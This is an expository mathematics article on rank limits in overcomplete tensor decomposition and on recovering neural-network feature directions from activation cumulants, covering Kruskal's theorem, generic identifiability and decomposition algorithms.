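# Rank limits in random overcomplete tensor decomposition and in recovering features from activation moments

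## What does it mean to recover features from the moments of activations?

Tensor decomposition splits a multi-way array of numbers into a sum of simple arrays, each a product of a few vectors. Statisticians use it to infer, from averages over data, hidden causes such as the separate voices in a mixed recording or the topics behind a collection of documents. The same mathematics applies to neural networks, where researchers can observe long lists of numbers inside the network and want to know which properties of the input produced them.

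A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer computes a vector of $d$ numbers, called the activation vector. In large language models $d$ is in the thousands, and the worked examples here use $d = 4096$. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work internally, try to break this vector into features. Here, a feature is a direction in $d$-dimensional activation space that we assume the network uses to represent one property of its input, such as being written in French. A single direction is the simplest case of the broader definition in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), where a feature is any geometric structure in that space that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

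### The linear feature model

If features are directions, the natural model of an activation vector $x$ is a weighted sum:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i\, a_i .$$

Here $r$ is the number of features, $a_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, a fixed vector with $d$ entries, and the number $s_i$ is how strongly that feature is present on the current input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the strengths $s_i$ may depend on the input in a very nonlinear way; only the step from strengths to activations is linear.

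The interesting case is $r > d$, which mathematicians call overcomplete and interpretability researchers call superposition. *Math for AI safety* (2026) motivates it by noting that a layer has thousands of dimensions, while the network seems to represent millions of concepts. A $d$-dimensional space has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions typically have an inner product of about $1/\sqrt{d} = 1/64$. Reading one feature then picks up a little interference from the others, which is tolerable if only a few features are active at a time.

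Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks do learn such arrangements. They trained toy models on synthetic features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. When the features were usually active, a model with two hidden dimensions kept only the two most important features. When the features were rarely active, it stored more features than it had dimensions, which required some overlap between their directions.

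It is less certain whether large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in these models as a hypothesis. They cite work in which neurons respond to several unrelated concepts even though features do not outnumber neurons, and they list representations that no single direction describes well. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) expresses a similar reservation about features with more complicated geometry. The mathematics that follows assumes the linear model.

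Recovering features in that model can mean finding the strengths $s_i$ on a given input or finding the directions $a_i$ themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and gives an example of why the strengths can be lost. If three unit directions lie in the plane at 120° to each other and all three features are equally active, their contributions add to zero, and no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active features. The directions may still be recoverable from many inputs taken together, and tensor methods are used to recover them.

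### Why averages of pairs are not enough

Suppose a researcher records $x$ on many inputs and keeps only averages. The average of $x$ is a single vector, which is too little to determine $r$ directions. The covariance matrix records how each pair of coordinates varies together. If the strengths $s_i$ are independent with variances $v_i$, the covariance is $\sum_i v_i\, a_i a_i^\top = AA^\top$, where $A$ is the $d \times r$ matrix with columns $\sqrt{v_i}\,a_i$.

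Now take any $r \times r$ orthogonal matrix $U$, that is, any rotation or reflection in $r$ dimensions. Since $UU^\top$ is the identity,

$$(AU)(AU)^\top = AA^\top ,$$

and the columns of $AU$ explain the covariance exactly as well as the true directions do. This is the rotation problem. Steurer, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Tensor decompositions, sum-of-squares proofs, and spectral algorithms*, present it as the main reason to prefer tensors to matrices. More data does not help, because the ambiguity is present in the exact covariance.

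Covariance does not determine the feature directions, even in two dimensions. Suppose two uncorrelated features of variance one have directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The covariance of the activations is the identity matrix, and it stays the same if both directions are rotated by 45°, to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Three such features with unit directions 120° apart give a covariance of 1.5 times the identity, however the three are rotated together. Two perpendicular vectors of length $\sqrt{1.5}$ give the same matrix, so the covariance does not determine the number of features either.

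### Tensors, moments and cumulants

Averages over triples of coordinates behave differently. A tensor of order $k$ is an array of numbers with $k$ indices, so a matrix has order two and a $d \times d \times d$ array has order three. Three vectors $a, b, c$ form a rank-one tensor $a \otimes b \otimes c$, whose entry in position $(j,k,l)$ is the product $a_j b_k c_l$. When all three vectors are equal to $a$, this tensor is written $a^{\otimes 3}$. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one terms that add up to it, and the vectors in those terms are its components. Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) note in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings* that decompositions of tensors of order three or higher into the minimum number of terms tend to be unique when the rank is small enough, unlike those of matrices.

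The $k$-th moment tensor of the data is the average of $x^{\otimes k}$. For order three, its entry $(h,i,j)$ is the average of $x_h x_i x_j$.

In the planar example, the extra index lets the third-order tensor distinguish two pairs of directions that have the same covariance. We can compare symmetric third-order tensors by evaluating $\sum_i \langle a_i, u\rangle^3$ for a test vector $u = (u_1, u_2)$. The directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ give $u_1^3 + u_2^3$, while the pair turned by 45° gives a different polynomial, $(u_1^3 + 3u_1u_2^2)/\sqrt2$. For the triple at 120°, with one direction at angle zero and $u$ a unit vector at angle $\theta$, the sum is $\tfrac34\cos 3\theta$. Its peaks lie exactly on the three directions and rotate with the triple.

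However, if the lengths of the three vectors are also unknown, the triple has six unknown coordinates, while a symmetric $2\times2\times2$ tensor has only four distinct entries. Other triples of unequal length then fit the tensor equally well. A third-order tensor can determine more components than there are dimensions, but not arbitrarily many.

Raw moments are also not quite the right averages. They contain products of different features' averages, and those products mix the directions. Cumulants are corrected moments from which these products have gone. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, define them through the function

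$$K_x(t) = \log \mathbb{E}\, e^{\langle t, x\rangle},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over inputs and $t$ is a vector of $d$ variables. The $k$-th cumulant tensor collects the $k$-th derivatives of $K_x$ at $t=0$.

With this definition the key formula takes three steps. Substituting the linear model turns $e^{\langle t,x\rangle}$ into a product of factors $e^{s_i\langle a_i,t\rangle}$. If the strengths $s_i$ are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages, and the logarithm converts it to a sum:

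$$K_x(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} K_{s_i}\big(\langle a_i, t\rangle\big).$$

Each differentiation with respect to $t$ then brings out one factor of $a_i$, by the chain rule. Three differentiations give

$$\kappa_3(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \kappa_3(s_i)\, a_i^{\otimes 3},$$

and a fourth gives

$$\kappa_4(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{r} \kappa_4(s_i)\, a_i^{\otimes 4}.$$

The numbers $\kappa_3(s_i)$ and $\kappa_4(s_i)$ are the ordinary cumulants of a single strength. The argument does not require $r \le d$, and *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) uses the formula for more sources than observed coordinates. Recovering features from activation moments therefore means estimating one of these tensors and decomposing it.

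In practice the third cumulant is easy to compute: subtract the mean from $x$ and average the third tensor power. The fourth needs a further correction. Write $y$ for $x$ minus its mean and $C$ for the covariance matrix. Then

$$\kappa_4(x)_{jklm} = \mathbb{E}[y_j y_k y_l y_m] - C_{jk}C_{lm} - C_{jl}C_{km} - C_{jm}C_{kl}.$$

Without the subtraction, every pair of independent features would leave a term built from both of their directions, and there are about $r^2/2$ pairs but only $r$ features.

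A feature can also be missing from the formula. If its strength is distributed symmetrically around its mean, then $\kappa_3 = 0$, so its direction is missing from the third-order tensor and can appear only in the fourth. If its strength is Gaussian, all cumulants above the second are zero, as Wang and Seigal note, so its direction is missing from every higher-order tensor as well. If the strengths of different features are correlated, the sum may include extra terms that mix their directions.

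### How much a rare feature contributes

Superposition depends on features being rare, so the weights for rare features matter. Let $s$ equal zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise take a random value $z$. Every raw moment of $s$ is then $p$ times the corresponding moment of $z$, and

$$\kappa_3(s) = p\,\mathbb{E}[z^3] - 3p^2\,\mathbb{E}[z^2]\,\mathbb{E}[z] + 2p^3\,(\mathbb{E}[z])^3 .$$

For small $p$ the first term dominates, and the weight is roughly proportional to $p$.

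With the synthetic features of Elhage and colleagues, where $z$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the expression simplifies to $p(1-p)^2/4$. A feature active on one input in a hundred has weight 0.00245. One active on one input in ten thousand has weight 0.000025, about a hundredth as much. The fourth-order weight for the same distribution is

$$\kappa_4(s) = \frac{p}{5} - \frac{5p^2}{6} + p^3 - \frac{3p^4}{8},$$

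again proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small. It also crosses zero near $p = 0.41$, so a feature active on about 41% of inputs would drop out of the fourth-order tensor altogether.

One can absorb a third-order weight into the length of its component, since $\kappa\, a^{\otimes 3} = (\kappa^{1/3}a)^{\otimes 3}$. Weights that differ by a factor of 100 then become lengths that differ by a factor of only about 4.6. But much of the theory of random tensors assumes components of equal length, and features with widely varying frequencies do not satisfy that assumption.

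### Generic, smoothed and random components

Probably no efficient method can decompose every tensor. Kothari and colleagues note that even computing the rank of a third-order tensor is NP-hard, so a fast method for all cases would also solve a large class of problems that computer scientists believe are intractable. Theorems therefore rely on assumptions about the components, and these assumptions affect which ranks an efficient method can handle.

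A theorem about generic components holds for all choices of components outside a set of measure zero, so it covers almost every tensor of the given rank. But it usually assumes exact data and exact arithmetic. Two components can be generic even though they differ only in the ninth decimal place and no one could tell them apart using noisy measurements.

Smoothed components deal with that weakness. An adversary picks any components, and a small random perturbation then moves each one. *Smoothed Analysis of Tensor Decompositions* (Bhaskara, Charikar and colleagues, 2013) introduced this model for overcomplete tensors, and *Efficient Tensor Decomposition* (2020) describes it as the quantitative counterpart of genericity. A method that works in this model must tolerate errors in its input.

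Random components are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, such as the uniform distribution on the unit sphere. This assumption is much stronger than genericity because it makes the components nearly perpendicular with high probability, which algorithms can exploit. For third-order tensors, according to Kothari and colleagues, known polynomial-time methods reach rank about $d^{3/2}$ for random components but only a constant multiple of $d$ for generic ones. Training shapes the feature directions of a real network, so they may not resemble random draws.

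### The gap between existence and computation

Whichever model applies, it helps to separate three questions that the word "recover" runs together.

- Does the exact tensor determine its components, up to order and scale? If so, they are identifiable, whatever the cost of computing them.
- Can an algorithm find them in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $d$? An exhaustive search over directions would take time exponential in $d$.
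- How many samples does it take to estimate the tensor well enough? Real data give the tensor plus an error, and *Smoothed Analysis in Unsupervised Learning via Decoupling* (2018) treats recovery under such an error as a problem separate from uniqueness.

Moments are hard to estimate from samples at realistic widths. For $d = 4096$, a third-order tensor has $d^3$, or about 69 billion, entries, and a fourth-order tensor has about 281 trillion. A feature with $p = 10^{-5}$ is active on about ten of a million independent inputs, so it has a small weight in the average and is hard to detect. *Tensor decomposition* (Tian, 2021) describes a trade-off in which higher-order tensors make the decomposition easier to compute but take more samples to estimate, which makes third-order methods appealing.

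The main puzzle remains even when we are given the exact third-order tensor of $r$ random components. As Wein (2022) explains in *Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials*, the tensor determines its components for $r$ up to a constant times $d^2$, but known polynomial-time algorithms find them only when $r \ll d^{3/2}$, meaning that $r$ is smaller than $d^{3/2}$ by at least a power of $\log d$. Wein also proved, for a closely related problem, that estimates computed as low-degree polynomials of the tensor's entries fail above $d^{3/2}$. This is evidence that the gap is due to a computational limit and not only to the algorithms found so far.

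For $d = 4096$, the lower threshold $d^{3/2}$ is 262,144, or 64 features per dimension, and the upper threshold $d^2$ is 16,777,216, or 4,096 features per dimension. Both thresholds give only the order of growth, since the first omits logarithmic factors and the second omits a constant below one. When the number of features lies between them, the tensor determines every feature direction, but no known polynomial-time algorithm can recover them.

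## How many components does a third-order tensor determine?

The $d^2$ threshold comes from theorems in algebraic geometry proved in the 2010s. In 1977, Joseph Kruskal proved that a third-order tensor can determine about 1.5 times as many components as it has dimensions. His theorem remains useful because it can show that a particular set of components is determined, while the later theorems apply only to almost all sets.

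### Kruskal's theorem

The Kruskal rank of a list of vectors is the largest $k$ for which every choice of $k$ vectors from the list is linearly independent. Ordinary rank requires only that some choice of $k$ vectors be independent. If a list contains two parallel vectors, its Kruskal rank is 1, no matter how many dimensions the list spans.

Let $T=\sum_{i=1}^r a_i\otimes b_i\otimes c_i$, and let $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$ be the Kruskal ranks of the three lists of vectors. Kruskal proved that if

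$$k_A+k_B+k_C \ \ge\ 2r+2,$$

then $T$ has rank $r$ and only one decomposition into $r$ terms, up to the order of the terms and the scaling of the vectors within each. In a third cumulant the three lists are the same, so the condition becomes $3k \ge 2r+2$.

Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013) outline the proof in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*. Summing the slices of the tensor, weighted by the entries of a test vector $w$, gives the matrix $\sum_i \langle c_i,w\rangle\, a_i b_i^\top$. Terms with $c_i$ perpendicular to $w$ vanish. Any other decomposition must give the same matrix for every $w$, including those that make many terms vanish and so lower the rank. Kruskal showed that, when the Kruskal ranks are large enough, this is possible only if its vectors are the original ones up to order and scale.

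The smallest overcomplete case that the condition covers has five components in four dimensions. One example consists of the four coordinate unit vectors and $(1,1,1,1)$. Any four of these five vectors are linearly independent, so $k=4$ and the condition holds, since $3\times 4 = 12 = 2\times 5+2$. The sum of their third tensor powers has a 2 in each of its four diagonal positions and a 1 in the other sixty, and no other five vectors produce it.

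If the fifth vector is instead $(1,1,0,0)$, it lies in the same plane as the first two coordinate directions, so the Kruskal rank falls to 2 and the condition fails. The tensor also no longer determines the five components. Within that plane, the third powers of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ add up to the same tensor as the third powers of just two vectors, approximately $(1.24,\,0.47)$ and $(0.47,\,1.24)$. The shortest decomposition therefore has four components instead of five, and two of the four don't match the direction of any feature.

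For components in general position, any $d$ of them are independent. The Kruskal rank is then $d$, and the condition becomes $3d \ge 2r+2$, or

$$r \le \tfrac{3d}{2}-1 .$$

At $d=4096$ this allows 6,143 components, or 1.5 per dimension. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, cite a result of Harm Derksen that the inequality cannot be relaxed even by one, because some decompositions that miss it by one are not unique. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as Rhodes (2009) points out in *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*. Most tensors still have unique decompositions at ranks far above Kruskal's limit.

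### Counting unknowns

A limit on that larger range comes from counting. The entries of a symmetric third-order tensor do not change when we permute the indices, so it has

$$\binom{d+2}{3}=\frac{d(d+1)(d+2)}{6}$$

distinct entries. Its $r$ components have $rd$ unknown coordinates. If $rd$ is larger than the number of entries, there are more unknowns than equations, and other components fit the tensor equally well, as with the three vectors in the plane. Uniqueness therefore requires

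$$r\le \frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{6}\approx \frac{d^2}{6}.$$

At $d = 4096$ the limit is 2,798,251 components, or about 683 per dimension. That is about a sixth of the rough figure $d^2$, but more than ten times $d^{3/2}$. The five vectors in four dimensions are exactly at the limit, since they have 20 coordinates in total and the tensor has 20 distinct entries.

Without symmetry, each term $a\otimes b\otimes c$ has $3d-2$ free parameters. The three vectors have $3d$ entries in total, and we subtract two because we can rescale the vectors without changing their product. The same argument then gives $d^3/(3d-2)$ components, or about $d^2/3$.

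A count like this can rule out uniqueness but cannot prove it, because some of the equations may be redundant. A sum of seven cubes in five dimensions has 35 coordinates, and the symmetric tensor has 35 distinct entries, but James Alexander and André Hirschowitz proved that a general tensor of this size needs eight cubes. The sums of seven cubes therefore form a set of dimension less than 35, and a typical one has infinitely many decompositions.

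The equations can also have several separate solutions, as $x^2=1$ does. According to *Refined methods for the identifiability of tensors* (Bocci, Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2013), a general $4\times4\times4$ tensor of rank 6 has two decompositions, although its terms have 60 free numbers in total, fewer than the tensor's 64 entries.

### Uniqueness for almost all tensors

Apart from such exceptions, the count is nearly right. For $d\ge4$, Bocci and colleagues proved that a generic $d\times d\times d$ tensor of rank $r$ has a unique decomposition whenever

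$$r\le\frac{d^3}{3d-2}-d .$$

At $d=4096$ this covers every rank up to 5,589,219, within 0.1% of the limit from counting.

The method examines how the tensor changes when its $r$ rank-one terms change slightly. The directions in which a term can move form a linear space, its tangent space, and the $r$ tangent spaces together span a larger space. Suppose that, for one particular choice of $r$ terms, this span does not contain the tangent space of any other rank-one tensor. Then almost every tensor of rank $r$ has a unique decomposition. One such choice is enough because the bad choices satisfy polynomial equations, and a polynomial that is nonzero at one point is nonzero almost everywhere. For small tensors, a computer can look for such a choice by picking terms at random.

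The theorem does not yet apply to moments. A moment tensor is symmetric, and the symmetric tensors have measure zero among all $d\times d\times d$ tensors, so every one of them could be an exception. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, settled the symmetric case. They proved that a generic symmetric third-order tensor has a unique symmetric decomposition for every

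$$r<\frac{(d+1)(d+2)}{6},$$

with one exception: for nine components in six dimensions there are exactly two decompositions.

At $d=4096$, the largest rank the theorem covers is 2,798,250. With one more component, there are as many unknowns as equations, and uniqueness fails. *The Hitchhiker guide to* (2018) cites a proof by Francesco Galuppi and Massimiliano Mella that, when these numbers are equal, the decomposition is unique only in a few classical cases, such as five components in four dimensions.

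*Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (2022) reduced the question of uniqueness to whether the set of sums of $r$ terms has the expected dimension. This condition fails for seven components in five dimensions.

The symmetric theorem compares only decompositions into terms of the form $a^{\otimes3}$, so a non-symmetric decomposition with as few terms might also exist. *Symmetric tensors and symmetric tensor rank* (2008) shows that symmetric rank and ordinary rank agree generically for $r\le d$, which leaves out the overcomplete case. This gap does not matter for recovering features, because the linear model with independent strengths already makes the third cumulant a sum of symmetric terms. The theorem also covers components with independent Gaussian entries, since they avoid any fixed set of measure zero with probability one.

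### Certifying a particular decomposition

Suppose a researcher has found 5,000 directions whose third powers add up to the measured tensor. The generic theorem makes it very plausible that they are the only ones, but this tensor could be an exception, and might well be if training has arranged the feature directions in a regular pattern. To be certain, the researcher needs a condition that can be checked on the directions themselves.

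Kruskal's condition is hard to check because computing the Kruskal rank requires finding the smallest linearly dependent group of vectors, which is NP-hard. A small dependent group can also make the condition fail for the whole set. For example, adding the sum of the first four coordinate directions to the full set of 4,096 makes five of the 4,097 vectors linearly dependent. The Kruskal rank is then 4, so the condition would require $12\ge 8{,}196$, which is false.

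Lovitz and Petrov replaced the single inequality with one for each group of components. For a group $S$ of $|S|$ components, let $\operatorname{rank} A_S$ be the number of dimensions that the vectors $a_i$ in the group span, and likewise for $B_S$ and $C_S$. The Lovitz–Petrov condition is

$$\operatorname{rank}A_S+\operatorname{rank}B_S+\operatorname{rank}C_S\ \ge\ 2|S|+2\quad\text{for every } S \text{ with } |S|\ge2 .$$

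If the condition holds, the decomposition is unique. In the example with 4,097 vectors, a group of $s$ vectors that includes all five dependent ones spans $s-1$ dimensions, and $3(s-1)\ge 2s+2$ for every $s\ge5$. Any other group is independent, and $3s\ge2s+2$ for every $s\ge2$. The condition therefore establishes uniqueness in this example, which Kruskal's condition cannot do. It also holds whenever Kruskal's condition does.

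The proof moves both decompositions to one side of the equation, which gives a set of at most $2r$ rank-one tensors that add to zero. Lovitz and Petrov showed that such a set must split into two groups whose spans have only the zero tensor in common, so each group must also add to zero. Repeating the argument splits the set further, until only pairs remain, each with one term from each decomposition. The two terms in a pair cancel, so they are equal apart from the change of sign.

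Checking the condition seems at least as hard as checking Kruskal's, since $r$ components have about $2^r$ groups. Lovitz and Petrov themselves described the cost as essentially the same. Sivan (2026), in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*, showed that it is much lower. Consider the function

$$f(S)=\operatorname{rank}A_S+\operatorname{rank}B_S+\operatorname{rank}C_S-2|S| .$$

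Adding a vector to a large group never raises the rank by more than adding it to a smaller group inside the large one. This makes $f$ submodular, so polynomial-time methods can minimize it over all groups without listing them. Sivan takes each pair of components in turn and minimizes $f$ over the groups that contain the pair, which excludes groups of fewer than two components. The condition holds exactly when all these minima are at least 2. Sivan also found a polynomial-time algorithm that computes the decomposition when the condition holds.

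However, the range does not grow for symmetric tensors, because taking $S$ to be the full set of components gives $3d\ge2r+2$ again. The limit is still 6,143 at $d=4096$. The improvement is that the condition tolerates local dependence. Kothari and colleagues obtained an efficiently checkable certificate for generic components up to just under $2d$, or about 8,000 at this width. They describe this result as the first uniqueness theorem to pass Kruskal's bound. The generic theorem for symmetric tensors covers over 300 times as many components as the certificate does.

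### Stability under noise

Noise can merge two nearly equal components, such as $(1,\,0.001)$ and $(1,\,-0.001)$. These are independent, so $k=2$, and Kruskal's condition holds with $6\ge6$. Their tensor has one entry equal to 2, three entries equal to 0.000002, and zeros elsewhere. If measurement errors of 0.000002 erase the three tiny entries, the result is a rank-one tensor with a single component, $(1,0)$ up to scale, even though the original components differ by 0.002 in their second coordinate.

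Numerical analysts measure this sensitivity with a condition number. When the errors are small, the error in the rank-one terms is at most roughly the condition number times the error in the tensor (*Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable*, 2018). *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite* (2019) states its main result in its title, but rare tensors with nearly coinciding terms can dominate that average, so a typical tensor need not be unstable. The definition of the condition number assumes that the perturbed tensor still has rank $r$, but an average over finitely many samples usually does not have rank $r$.

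Bhaskara and colleagues proved a version of Kruskal's theorem that allows any small error. Their robust Kruskal rank, with parameter $\tau$, is the largest $k$ for which every $k$ of the vectors form a matrix whose smallest singular value is at least $1/\tau$. The smallest singular value measures how far the vectors are from being linearly dependent. In the example above, this value is about 0.0014, so the robust Kruskal rank is 2 only if $\tau$ is at least about 707.

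Their theorem assumes that the robust Kruskal ranks add up to at least $2r+2$ and that the components have bounded length. Suppose that another set of $r$ bounded terms reproduces the tensor to within $\varepsilon$. Its vectors then match the true ones to within $\varepsilon'$, up to order and scale, provided that

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\varepsilon'}{r^6\cdot P},$$

where $P$ is a polynomial in $d$, $\tau$ and the bounds on length. A researcher can therefore fit $r$ terms to a noisy tensor and know that a close enough fit has nearly the right components.

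The difficult part was keeping the loss polynomial. A direct adaptation of Kruskal's proof takes about $k$ steps, each of which multiplies the error by $\tau d$, so it needs an initial error below $1/(\tau d)^k$. With $k=d=4096$, that is less than $10^{-14{,}000}$ even for $\tau=1$. Bhaskara and colleagues found a different induction that avoids this accumulation. Since the sampling error in a moment typically shrinks polynomially with the number of samples, polynomially many samples are enough to determine the components under their condition. However, their procedure for finding the components takes time exponential in $r^2$.

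A polynomial sample bound can still be impractically large. At the limit of 6,143 components, the factor $r^6$ is about $5\times10^{22}$. To guarantee components accurate to 0.01, the theorem therefore requires a tensor accurate to about $2\times10^{-25}$, well beyond ordinary double-precision arithmetic. Sampling error falls as the inverse square root of the sample size, so that accuracy would take on the order of $10^{49}$ samples. The guarantee covers the worst case, and well-separated components may need far fewer samples.

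The robust theorem also applies only up to $r=3d/2-1$. The generic theorems apply up to about $d^2/6$ for symmetric tensors, but they don't bound how much errors in the tensor affect the components.

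## How far do algorithms get without assuming random components?

A generic $d\times d\times d$ tensor of rank $r$ determines its components for $r$ up to order $d^2$, but the known polynomial-time algorithms for generic components all reach their limits below $r=2d$. Each extends a classical method that works up to $r=d$, but they do so in different ways.

### Simultaneous diagonalization

The classical method combines the slices of the tensor into two matrices and reads the components off the eigenvectors of their quotient. Take a symmetric tensor $T=\sum_i a_i^{\otimes3}$ with $r=d$ linearly independent components, and pick a random vector $u$. Adding up the slices, weighted by the entries of $u$, gives a matrix that Tian calls a random contraction:

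$$T_u=\sum_{i}\langle a_i,u\rangle\,a_ia_i^\top = A D_u A^\top .$$

The columns of $A$ are the components, and $D_u$ is the diagonal matrix with entries $\langle a_i,u\rangle$. A second random vector $v$ gives $T_v=AD_vA^\top$. Since $A$ is square and invertible, the two inner factors cancel in the quotient:

$$T_vT_u^{-1}=A D_v A^\top (A^\top)^{-1}D_u^{-1}A^{-1}=A\,(D_vD_u^{-1})\,A^{-1}.$$

The components are therefore eigenvectors of $T_vT_u^{-1}$, with eigenvalues $\langle a_i,v\rangle/\langle a_i,u\rangle$. If no two components are parallel, these eigenvalues are distinct for random $u$ and $v$, so the matrix has no other eigendirections. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the components' lengths.

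For example, let the components be $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. The two slices of the tensor are

$$T_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&5\end{pmatrix},\qquad T_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&5\\5&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{and}\qquad T_2T_1^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This last matrix has eigenvalues $2$ and $-1$, and its eigenvectors point along $(1,2)$ and $(1,-1)$. To find the lengths, we write $T=c_1(1,2)^{\otimes3}+c_2(1,-1)^{\otimes3}$. Comparing two entries gives $c_1+c_2=2$ and $2c_1-c_2=1$, so both coefficients are 1.

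With fewer than $d$ components, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse. For a tensor $\sum_i a_i\otimes b_i\otimes c_i$ without symmetry, the method requires linearly independent $a_i$, linearly independent $b_i$, and no two parallel $c_i$. Koiran and Oliveira (2025), in *Tensor decomposition beyond uniqueness, with an application to the minrank problem*, point out that Robert Jennrich did not discover the algorithm often named after him. The first published version seems to date from 1993.

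When $r>d$, the formula $T_u=AD_uA^\top$ still holds, but $A$ now has more columns than rows and no inverse, so nothing cancels. Consider again the four coordinate unit vectors in four dimensions together with $(1,1,1,1)$, a set that Kruskal's theorem shows to be determined by its tensor. With $u=(1,1,1,1)$ and $v=(1,2,3,4)$, the matrix $T_vT_u^{-1}$ sends the first coordinate vector to

$$\tfrac1{17}(23,\,2,\,-2,\,-6),$$

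which is not a multiple of it. None of the other four components is an eigenvector either. Different random choices would not help, because a $4\times4$ matrix with distinct eigenvalues has only four eigendirections and there are five components to find. At $d=4096$ the method can recover 4,096 components but not 4,097.

### Cancelling the extra components

Some special choices of $u$ and $v$ do work in this example. If both are perpendicular to $(1,1,1,1)$, the fifth component drops out of both contractions. With $u=(1,1,-1,-1)$ and $v=(1,2,-4,1)$, the quotient $T_vT_u^{-1}$ is diagonal with entries $1,2,4,-1$, and its eigenvectors are the four coordinate vectors. Subtracting their cubes from the tensor leaves the cube of $(1,1,1,1)$.

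In *Overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition, blind deconvolution and Gaussian mixture models*, Chen and Rademacher (2020) turned this idea into an algorithm for symmetric tensors with $d+k$ components. Since the components are unknown, the algorithm draws $u$ and $v$ at random, which works when both are nearly perpendicular to $k$ of them. It recovers the other $d$ by simultaneous diagonalization, subtracts their contribution, and decomposes the remainder in the same way. It repeats this with new draws until the resulting components add up to the input tensor within a set tolerance. The robust version of Kruskal's theorem then ensures that these components are close to the true ones.

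The theorem formally covers up to $3d/2-1$ components, the same limit as Kruskal's, but its running-time bound is polynomial in $d^k$. At $d=4096$, $d^k$ is about $10^{36}$ for $k=10$ extra components, so the method is practical only for very small $k$.

Suppose data come from $d$ Gaussian clusters with the same unknown covariance. Subtracting the overall mean makes the $d$ cluster centres linearly dependent, so simultaneous diagonalization alone is no longer guaranteed to recover them. Chen and Rademacher recover the centres by allowing one extra component ($k=1$). Their analysis also allows for errors in the tensor, which matters when moments are estimated from samples.

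### Extending matrices until they commute

*An Efficient Uniqueness Theorem for Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition* (Koiran, 2024) gave the first efficient algorithm for decomposing generic third-order tensors whose rank exceeds the dimension $d$ by a constant factor. Before it, no one knew how to decompose such tensors efficiently at rank $1.01d$.

Let $T_1,T_2,\dots$ be the slices of the tensor, with $T_1$ invertible, and let $N_i=T_1^{-1}T_i$. When $r=d$, all the $N_i$ have the same eigenvectors, so they commute: $N_iN_j=N_jN_i$. When $r>d$ they generally do not. But we can place each one in the corner of a larger $r\times r$ matrix,

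$$Z_i=\begin{pmatrix}N_i&B_i\\C_i&E_i\end{pmatrix},$$

so that the $Z_i$ do commute. Comparing the upper-left blocks of $Z_iZ_j$ and $Z_jZ_i$ gives

$$N_iN_j-N_jN_i=B_jC_i-B_iC_j .$$

Each product on the right passes through only $r-d$ dimensions, so the left side has rank at most $2(r-d)$. The rank must therefore satisfy

$$r\ \ge\ d+\tfrac12\operatorname{rank}(N_iN_j-N_jN_i),$$

a lower bound that Volker Strassen published in 1983. In the example with five components, this difference has rank 2 for suitable combinations of the slices, and the bound gives $4+1=5$.

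Koiran's algorithm reverses the construction. It computes the enlarged matrices $Z_i$ from the $N_i$, then treats the $Z_i$ as slices of a larger tensor. This tensor has $r$ components in $r$ dimensions, so the algorithm can decompose it by simultaneous diagonalization. The components of the original tensor follow from those of the larger one. Finding the smallest enlargement by diagonalizable matrices is NP-hard in general, but Koiran shows that for generic components in this range the enlargement is essentially unique and easy to compute.

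The conditions for this uniqueness limit the rank. For any three of the matrices, $N_k$, $N_l$ and $N_m$, the column spaces of $N_kN_l-N_lN_k$ and $N_kN_m-N_mN_k$ must together span $3(r-d)$ dimensions. Only $d$ are available, so $3(r-d)\le d$, or $r\le 4d/3$. At $d=4096$ this allows up to 5,461 components.

That is fewer than the 6,143 allowed by Kruskal's theorem, but the algorithm needs only four slices, and for a $d\times d\times4$ tensor Kruskal's theorem guarantees uniqueness only up to rank $d+1$. Koiran and Oliveira have since generalized simultaneous diagonalization to repeated eigenvalues, and they expect that using their version in the last step of Koiran's algorithm would extend its range.

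### Koszul–Young flattenings

Another way to handle more than $d$ components starts from a flattening, a fixed map that turns a tensor $T$ into a matrix $M(T)$. Suppose each of the $r$ rank-one terms in $T$ contributes a matrix of rank $m$, and these contributions do not overlap. Then $M(T)$ has rank $rm$, and dividing by $m$ gives $r$. If $M(T)$ has $N$ rows, this can work only if $r\le N/m$, so we want $N/m$ to be as large as possible. A single slice has $N=d$ and $m=1$, which gives a limit of $d$.

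Strassen's construction does better by arranging three slices in a $3d\times3d$ matrix:

$$M(T)=\begin{pmatrix}0&-T_3&T_2\\T_3&0&-T_1\\-T_2&T_1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

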